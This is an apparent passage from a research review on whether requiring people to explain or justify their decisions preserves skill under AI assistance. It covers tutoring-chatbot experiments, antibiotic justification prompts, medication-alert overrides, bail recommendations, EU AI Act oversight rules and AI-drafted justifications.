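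A standard chatbot gave full answers. A second gave an answer, then asked students to explain it in their own words, corrected any mistakes, and asked again if necessary. A third presented counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives. The fourth gave guided hints but not the solution. After each task, students rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

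| Compared with the standard chatbot | Concept: difference in marks (*d*) | Adjusted *p* | Puzzle: difference in marks (*d*) | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.74 | .073 | 0.70 | .097 |
| Counterarguments | 0.32 | .970 | 0.74 | .080 |
| Guided hints | 0.56 | .254 | 1.14 | .002 |

The differences are in standard deviations. The researchers adjusted the *p* values because making three comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. Only the benefit of guided hints on the puzzle passed the usual threshold of .05. The gains from self-explanation are large enough to matter if they are real, and with about 21 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment also doesn't show that hints work better than self-explanation, because Eleftheriou and colleagues compared each new chatbot only with the standard one.

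Students who used the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average and earned 1.90 marks out of 3. Students who explained the answers rated their understanding at 4.32 and earned 2.36 marks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated itself at 91 and scored 63, while the second rated itself at 83 and scored 79. The gap between rating and score was 28 points in the first group and 4 in the second, mostly because the second group gave better answers and partly because it rated itself lower.

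This result is encouraging for explanation requirements, but the conversion assumes that self-ratings and marks are comparable, even though they measure different things. The researchers don't report a statistical test of the gap. They also sometimes overstate the standard group's overconfidence by comparing its self-rating on the concept with its much lower mark on the puzzle (1.40 out of 4).

The paper reports that students who explained answers finished the concept task significantly faster than students with the standard chatbot, but its test statistic suggests they were slower. The statistic for time is positive, and in the paper's results for the number of messages and the marks, a positive value means that the self-explanation group had more. Readers can't check which is right because the paper gives no average times. Slower is more plausible, because these students had an extra explanation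 to write. If they were slower, some of their higher marks may reflect more time on the task.

The chatbots also differed in more than their teaching methods. The standard one gave long answers, while the other three usually wrote one or two paragraphs and also offered summaries and quizzes. Students in the self-explanation group gave only about one explanation per task. One described scrolling back up to the chatbot's answer to check her understanding, so she probably relied less on memory than she would have if the answer had been hidden. Others thought the request for an explanation was part of the chatbot's answer and weren't sure they had to respond.

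This experiment is a weaker test of unaided performance than the two with programmers. Students answered the questions right after the conversation, and Eleftheriou and colleagues say they cannot tell whether what students learned would last without the AI.

### Leaving the answer to the user

The guided-hints chatbot differed from the standard one mainly in that it didn't solve the puzzle for students, even if they asked. It divided the problem into steps and nudged them towards the next one. Students could click a button to get the full solution, but hardly any did. The guided-hints group exchanged significantly more messages with the chatbot than the standard group did, and didn't report a heavier workload.

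Earlier experiments also suggest that people learn more when they have to reach the conclusion themselves. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In the first, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but they didn't learn. In the second, people chose first and then saw the recommendation and explanation. Their decisions also improved, but they learned nothing measurable. In the third, people saw only an explanation and had to work out the answer from it. They made better decisions and also learned.

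These results are some evidence against the idea that answering first preserves skill. People in the second experiment attempted every decision themselves and then received the reasons for a better one, which we might expect to help them learn. Gajos and Mamykina think people engaged more deeply with an explanation when they needed it to reach a decision. People can accept or reject a recommendation without reading the reasons for it. However, the experiments tested whether people gained knowledge about nutrition. An experienced physician who answers first uses knowledge she already has, which might help her keep it even if she learns nothing new.

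Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a related pattern in a much larger trial, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Students who used a standard version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on an exam after the researchers took the AI away. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. Compared with the students who practised without AI, this group did 127% better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam.

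The hints largely prevented the harm, but the students' enormous advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought that both versions were teaching mathematics very well. In the teach-back experiment, too, the explanations only brought people roughly back to the level of those who had worked without AI. Hints and explanations therefore look valuable if people are going to use AI anyway, but less so if the alternative is ordinary practice.

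People may still be able to learn when the AI gives them the answer. In 2025 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which explain the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made. If a physician is likely to mistake a certain harmless polyp for a precancerous one, an ordinary explanation would list the features of harmless polyps, while a contrastive one would point out which feature of precancerous polyps is missing. In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI.

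This is probably the best evidence that a machine explanation can build skill if it addresses the mistake the user would otherwise make. The software has to predict that mistake correctly, which may be easier with beginners, who tend to share misconceptions, than with experts. Eleftheriou and colleagues based their counterarguments partly on this research. Their students saw about 2.5 of the chatbot's questions per task but answered only about 0.8, which may be one reason the benefit was uncertain.

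### Four weeks of judging the news

All of the tests so far came soon after the practice, but Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot looked up the headline on the web, examined the image, and argued for the right answer with evidence.

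When participants were wrong at first, they changed their minds in 81% of their conversations with the chatbot, and their accuracy on the items they discussed rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But they didn't get better at judging new items. Their accuracy on the test at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline was on fake items rather than real ones.

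According to the abstract, AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. But the 15-point drop it cites comes from tests taken minutes after people had used the chatbot. Judgements at the start of each session better measure lasting skill, because participants had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. Those judgements were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The loss may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

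Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions. The colonoscopy studies fit this pattern, since the clear decline was among the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days.

Every participant used the chatbot, so we don't know how people would have changed over three sessions without it. They may have grown bored, or the items in later sessions may have been harder. The later sessions also ended with six items instead of four, though the researchers excluded the two repeated ones from the analysis. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks. The study provides fairly good evidence that people failed to improve, since three sessions of detailed explanations produced no sign of learning, but much weaker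 evidence that the chatbot made them worse.

The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with accuracy on fake items. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate when they judged items alone at the start of a session (*r* = 0.46), and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be less accurate (*r* = −0.31). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that questions may help people learn. But the chatbot received each participant's first judgement and adapted its replies to it. It could confirm a correct judgement and ask questions, but it had to correct a wrong one. Participants' accuracy may therefore have shaped the conversations, rather than the reverse.

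While people were using the chatbot, guiding questions were weakly correlated with slightly lower accuracy. A company that tested its chatbot only by how often users reached the right answer might well remove the questions, even if people were learning from them. However, Eleftheriou and colleagues cite research by Blasco and Charisi on school chatbots as a warning that questions may increase engagement without increasing learning.

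### From learners to established experts

None of these experiments tested whether explaining helps experts keep a skill they already have. The engineers in the Anthropic trial were professionals, but the quiz was about a library they had never used, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The news readers may already have had some ability to spot fakes, but the researchers didn't choose them for it. The colonoscopy studies did measure professionals' established skill over several months, but those doctors didn't have to explain anything.

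Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that teach-back might only burden expert programmers. Educational psychologists have described an expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners stops helping people, or even hinders them, once they know the material. An expert who has to explain routine code before using it may already understand everything the marker checks for, and would only lose time.

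However, Sankaranarayanan cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly skilled management consultants relied too much on AI for tasks it did badly. If experts also stop thinking when they have AI, they might need something that makes them think. That is a sensible reason to test teach-back with experts, but the experiment concerns how people rely on AI while they have it, not what they can do without it.

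Sankaranarayanan also doesn't know whether the benefit would survive months of professional work, or whether people under time pressure would go back to clicking the button. One proposal is to relax the requirement as a user's explanations improve. This makes sense for beginners, who need less support as they learn. For experts, the requirement might have to become stricter over time, since a physician needs little help when the software arrives but may need much more practice after five years of agreeing with it.

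## Workplace and legal rules that demand written reasons

Hospitals and courts have long asked professionals to explain why they override software, most of it much simpler than today's AI. A doctor may have to enter a reason for ignoring a warning in a medical-record system, and a judge may have to say why he is departing from a recommended bail decision. Researchers have followed such rules for months or years, long enough to see what happens when giving reasons becomes routine or is no longer required. They measured what people decided and wrote, but none of them tested professional skill directly.

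### Explaining an antibiotic prescription

Antibiotics don't help against most colds or acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of changing this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one or more of the three for 18 months. All the clinicians, including those in the control group, received education about the prescribing guidelines.

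One of the three interventions was called "accountable justification". When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an illness that didn't need one, the record system prompted her to justify it in her own words. It displayed a warning that her text would appear in the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note, and that if she left the box empty, the record would state that she had given no justification. She could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription. In another intervention, the system suggested treatments other than antibiotics. In the third, called peer comparison, clinicians received monthly emails comparing their rates of inappropriate prescribing with those of the clinicians who had the lowest rates.

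The outcome was the share of visits for such illnesses in which the clinician prescribed an antibiotic anyway. This is a fairly good measure of decisions because the guidelines define what counts as a mistake.

| | Start of trial | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
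| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

Justification and peer comparison both reduced inappropriate prescribing significantly more than education alone, while the effect of suggesting alternatives could have been due to chance. The rate also fell by 11 percentage points in the control group, which received only education, perhaps because the clinicians knew that researchers were watching. A hospital that had introduced the justification prompt without a comparison group would therefore have credited it with a reduction of 18 points instead of seven.

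This is strong evidence that requiring written reasons can change what professionals do at work, but it is less clear why. Some clinicians may have reconsidered whether the patient needed the drug. Others may not have wanted a colleague to read a weak excuse, or may not have wanted to type. The trial can't distinguish between these motives. Although the difference hardly matters for the patient, it matters a good deal for expertise, because only the first involves using judgement.

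The clinicians also knew which answer the prompt favoured. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards them, which is a danger when the audience may be wrong. In this trial, the rule was meant to produce that shift, because researchers and clinicians already agreed on what good prescribing looked like. A physician deciding whether to trust an AI's label has no such agreement to rely on, and the trial included nothing like a machine that is usually right but occasionally wrong.

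Later research is consistent with the trial. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children's medicine, found that measures involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or digital tools alone.

### After the prompts stopped

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the clinicians for 12 months after the prompts and emails ended. The results are reported in *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had had to justify their prescriptions, but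 kept falling among the controls, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The starting rates in the article differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.

The justification group's advantage over the controls shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. About 4 of the 6.5 points lost came from its own clinicians prescribing more, and the rest came from the controls prescribing less. The peer comparison group's rate also rose, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but it remained significantly lower than the controls' rate.

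Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. All the clinicians had been taught the guidelines, and those who had spent 18 months writing about them would probably not forget them faster than those who hadn't. They presumably knew throughout that antibiotics don't cure colds, but acted on that knowledge more consistently while they expected to have to write. If 18 months of prompts had built a habit of asking whether the patient needed the drug, the habit should have continued after the prompts stopped, but most of the effect didn't last.

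Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts stopped, but were less likely to notice when a monthly email did. Peer comparison may also have led them to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. Both explanations are plausible, but the results CIDRAP reports compare each group only with the controls, so they don't establish that peer comparison lasts longer than justification. The clinicians were also all volunteers.

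The effect of feedback can also fade. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had used an educational session and peer comparison. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so almost half of the improvement was lost. The study had no control group, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

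Linder and colleagues conclude that institutions should consider keeping such measures in place for the long term. That is sensible if the aim is better prescribing in the near future, but a permanent prompt is less help in preparing doctors to manage when their software fails, because a failure that disables the AI may well disable the prompt too.

### What doctors enter when they override a warning

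The antibiotic prompt requested a free-text reason and displayed it where colleagues would see it. Most demands for reasons in medicine are much weaker. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn her about an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. If she goes ahead, the software prompts her to choose a reason from a menu. These warnings come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but overriding one is much like overruling an AI recommendation.

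Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined all 4.4 million medication-related alerts that clinical decision support produced at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them.

| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
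| No reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed the drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician's clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| Other menu choices | 5.4% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

The first two rows account for 81% of the overrides, and neither contains a reason. The most common choice only confirms the override itself. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 9,158 were meaningless characters, such as one letter typed four times. Only around 4,300 entries had any content, or one for every thousand overrides, and some of those recorded little more than that a doctor had decided.

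Yet most of the overrides seem to have been sound. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of them against the patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and four fifths of all alerts warned about duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of these duplicate warnings. Overriding those is reasonable, and requiring a thoughtful written reason each time would have wasted a lot of effort.

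The risk lies in overriding the few alerts that mattered. The pharmacists approved only 23 of the 37 overrides they checked for drug allergies, and 16 of the 37 for new drug allergies. They checked similar numbers of most kinds of alert, so the overall 79.5% isn't an estimate for all four million. An auditor reading only the recorded reasons would have been very unlikely to tell a dangerous override from a harmless one.

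A more informative menu doesn't necessarily produce more reliable reasons. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, where many of the useless warnings had already been removed. Clinicians overrode about 60% of the serious alerts and had to pick a reason each time, such as "will monitor as recommended". The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and checked the reasons against what the patients' charts showed had happened next.

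They judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed that only 43 (35.5%) had done so. Clinicians who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases (60%). Staff physicians made 42% of the appropriate overrides but 61% of those without follow-through, so senior clinicians did not always do what they had promised. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode most often, so the figures are probably worse than they would be for clinicians in general.

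In 80 cases from the same charts, the clinician chose "other" and left the explanation blank. In 70 of these, the researchers found a possible reason elsewhere in the notes, most often that the patient had taken the two drugs together before. Whether the explanation box is filled in therefore doesn't reliably show whether the clinician had a good reason.

Doctors often give stock phrases like these. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor", "patient tolerated before" and "no reasonable alternatives" among the most common reasons for overriding alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease that appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those they chose an option saying they would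 measure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. They also typed 98 comments, including some that could help improve the alert, because in them doctors wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or explained that they disagreed with the recommendation.

The people who design the menu are partly responsible for this, since a doctor can only choose from the phrases they provide. These records are a poor measure of engagement and don't measure skill, but they do show how doctors treat an easily answered request for reasons after thousands of repetitions.

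### Which choice needs the reason

All of these rules require reasons for one choice but not the other. The doctor must explain overriding a warning but can follow it without giving a reason. The effort of writing an explanation then changes which decisions are worth making.

Suppose a caseworker reviews an AI's suggestion for handling a file, and the right choice saves 20 minutes of later work compared with the wrong one. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong. If she overrides it, she gains 20 minutes with probability *p* and loses 20 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she gains 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is (2*p* − 1) × 20. If writing the reason takes *c* minutes, overriding pays only when

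(2*p* − 1) × 20 > *c*.

If she doesn't have to write a reason, she should override the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If she must give a reason for overriding, the threshold for *p* is 50% plus *c*/40. If she must instead give a reason for accepting, it is 50% minus *c*/40.

| Minutes of writing | Reason only to override | Reason only to accept | Reason for both |
|---|---|---|---|
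| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI is 70% likely to be wrong about a file, and overriding it would gain 8 minutes on average. If she has to write a reason only when she overrides, a three-minute reason still leaves a net gain, but a ten-minute reason leaves a net loss, so she lets a probable error through. The rule was meant to make her careful, but it makes her defer to the AI more often. If she has to write a reason either way, the writing time no longer affects her decision and only the merits of the case count, although she now spends that time on every file.

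The calculation gives her time and the organisation's equal weight, but in practice she writes the reason and somebody else often benefits. If she gives the later savings only half their weight, a reason that takes three minutes to write raises her threshold for overriding to 65%. If the reason takes ten minutes, she never overrides, even when she is certain.

A rule that demands written reasons for only one choice can still be right, because people may overestimate how often the machine is wrong. If the caseworker's estimates are always ten points too high, having to spend four minutes writing a reason raises her threshold for overriding the machine to 60%, which corrects her bias exactly. And where an institution knows which choice tends to be the mistake, such as prescribing antibiotics for colds, it makes sense to require a written reason for that choice. The rule becomes a problem when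 an institution employs people to catch a machine's errors and then gives them extra work for each one they catch.

### Judges and the recommended default in Kentucky

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has calculated risk scores to help judges make this decision since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force in 2011, which had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for instance, and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

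In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from this recommendation, but they had to give a reason. The law made no recommendation for defendants at high risk. Just before the law, 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, and judges set no money bail in only 32% of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the cut-off to estimate how the law changed judges' decisions. Under the law, a defendant with 13 points received a recommendation and one with 14 points did not, although the two were nearly identical. Albright compared the jump in judges' decisions at that line before and after the law, and also compared the low and moderate groups as a whole with the high-risk group. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low and moderate risk.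 The law also required judges to look at the risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so Albright attributes a smaller rise, of 30 to 40% in borderline cases, to the recommendation itself.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame with the legislature if the defendant then commits a crime. Everybody can see that mistake, whereas nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that judges learned something new, since the scores were already available. But the same law introduced the duty to give reasons, which covered the same cases, so some of the effect may have come from judges who found it easier to follow the default than to explain departing from it.

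Even so, judges often departed from the default. In an analysis published by the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the default about two thirds of the time. Release rates in these groups rose from 63% to 67%, whereas following every recommendation would have raised them by 37 points.

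These figures are compatible with Albright's because they measure different things. Many defendants were already paying their bail and going home, so dropping the demand for money changed what they paid rather than whether they were free. The effect also seems to have worn off. Megan Stevenson, the legal scholar who first studied the reform, found that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. The antibiotic prompt also changed behaviour at first without creating a lasting habit, but in Kentucky the judges reverted while the rule was still in force.

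These findings show that having to give a reason won't make professionals follow a recommendation they dislike, particularly when a brief stock reason is accepted. They don't show whether the judges were right to depart from the default, since that would require knowing which defendants would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), magistrates in Harris County, Texas, must state their reasons, aloud on the record or in writing, whenever they require a secured bond, which usually means money in advance. They receive a recommendation on release beforehand, but they must explain a secured bond whether or not it was recommended. Under a rule like Kentucky's, which requires reasons for departing from the recommendation, a magistrate who received a harsh recommendation could jail someone without explanation but would have to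 justify releasing him. The Harris County design seems better when one of the choices does more harm to the person affected, because magistrates cannot avoid explaining that choice by agreeing with the software.

### Clerks and job seekers in Poland

Polish clerks behaved very differently from Kentucky's judges. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get, with very little available to those in the third. The interviewing clerk could change the result, and the government described the program as a tool to assist clerks. Researchers working with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

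Clerks had little time for each person. Some thought the computer was more objective than they were, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed its answer. Nobody would ask them about a profile they left unchanged. In the caseworker's calculation, *c* was large for changing a profile, mostly because of worry rather than typing, and zero for leaving it unchanged.

The low figure doesn't show how many mistakes the clerks let through, because there was no independent measure of which profile each person should have had. It also doesn't include every intervention, since a clerk who wanted a different result could influence it earlier by how she recorded an answer, without it counting as an override. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its constitutional court had objected to the legal basis.

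Judges and clerks received recommendations with similar formal status, but the judges overruled theirs in most cases and the clerks almost never did. Judges have independence, legal training and a public role as decision-makers, while the clerks had a supervisor and a queue of work. A rule requiring written reasons probably matters less than whether the people subject to it believe they are allowed to disagree.

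### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight of AI, requires explanations, but not from the person using the system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits.

The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term used in the Act. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a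 match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a seriously adverse decision about them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful account of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

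Under the Act, providers must supply information, organisations must assign competent staff, and affected people are entitled to reasons on request. The Act doesn't require a caseworker to write anything before she accepts a recommendation. An organisation could add such a rule so that it has reasons to show a claimant who asks, which would support the claimant's right to contest the decision. The Act doesn't address whether writing those reasons maintains the caseworker's skills. It requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how they should remain competent after years of overseeing.

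Most of this isn't yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that amendments effective from 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those duties, but it concerns systems on the same list, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

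### Programmers who must understand what they submit

Open-source software projects have gone further than the law. Anyone can propose a change, and a few maintainers, often volunteers, review it. AI lets people produce proposals more quickly, but reviewing them takes as long as before.

LLVM, a set of tools that many programming languages depend on, lets contributors use AI but requires them to read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. They remain fully accountable for the contribution and should be able to answer questions about it. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has a stricter rule. Contributors must be able to explain, without the help of AI, what their change does and how it interacts with the rest of the system. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, forbids AI-generated contributions.

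Ghostty's rule amounts to teach-back, and it is closer to a test of unaided performance than anything in the hospital systems. But maintainers check a contributor's understanding by asking questions during review, not with software as in the programming experiment, and they will never ask a hard question about most contributions. The prospect of being asked may be enough to motivate someone who cares about her reputation in the project to understand her change, but not a stranger who hopes to get one change accepted and move on.

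The projects adopted these rules mainly to save reviewers' time. A contributor who understands her code has already done some of the checking, so everyone after her has less to check. Staying a better programmer would be a welcome side effect for her, but I know of no study that has measured it. The rules are better than the override menus in one respect, because someone who knows the subject may reply to the reason and ask a follow-up question.

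### When the AI can write the reason too

Every rule described so far was easier to evade than to satisfy, but writing a good justification used to take some thought. A physician can now ask a language model to justify accepting a label and get a fluent, specific and medically respectable paragraph in seconds. In the caseworker's calculation, *c* falls almost to zero, so the rule no longer discourages overrides or prompts her to look at the file.

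In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested how much AI suggestions shape what people write when they are free to ignore them. The 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks, at least one with an AI suggestion beside the text box. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline with key points for the creative one. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and tone. They applied the same measures to texts by people who hadn't seen the suggestion, because two people writing about the same story will overlap anyway.

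People who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. A physician is in the same position when she sees the software's explanation above an empty box for her own. Her reasons can end up resembling the software's even if she copies nothing. An auditor who finds that the two agree will take this as confirmation, when the software's explanation may only have influenced hers.

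The experiment is limited as evidence about justification because nobody had to defend a decision. The suggestions were also all accurate, so borrowing from them wasn't a mistake, and the researchers say that resembling good AI output can be beneficial. The complete answer and the outline belonged to different tasks, so it is hard to say whether an outline would leave people more independent.

The exclusions during recruitment may be more telling. Welzel and Vincent explicitly told participants not to use any outside language model, but still had to exclude seven of the original 54 for apparently doing so. They cite an earlier estimate that between 33% and 46% of online workers used such models for a text-production task. These people were paid small sums to write about a short story. A doctor with 30 justifications to complete at the end of a shift has a stronger motive to use a model, and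 her employer may have put the drafting tool in the window where she writes them.

Welzel and Vincent also draw on the idea of a "mental proof", a behaviour that lets others infer what someone is thinking. Written reasons used to work this way. It was hard to explain why a polyp looked harmless without having looked at it, so a good explanation was some evidence that the writer had examined the polyp. Once a model can produce the explanation from the label alone, the explanation is no longer evidence of an examination, even if it is entirely true.

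Showing people how much they borrow from the AI might be a partial remedy. Welzel and Vincent built a writing interface that displays the similarity between the user's text and the AI's suggestion as the user types. The four students who tried it while thinking aloud seemed to become more aware of what they had taken from the AI. Four people are too few to show that it works, and users could also learn to change the wording while keeping the AI's idea. An employer who wants to know whether a reason is the physician's own would probably learn more by asking her in person, with the screen turned off.
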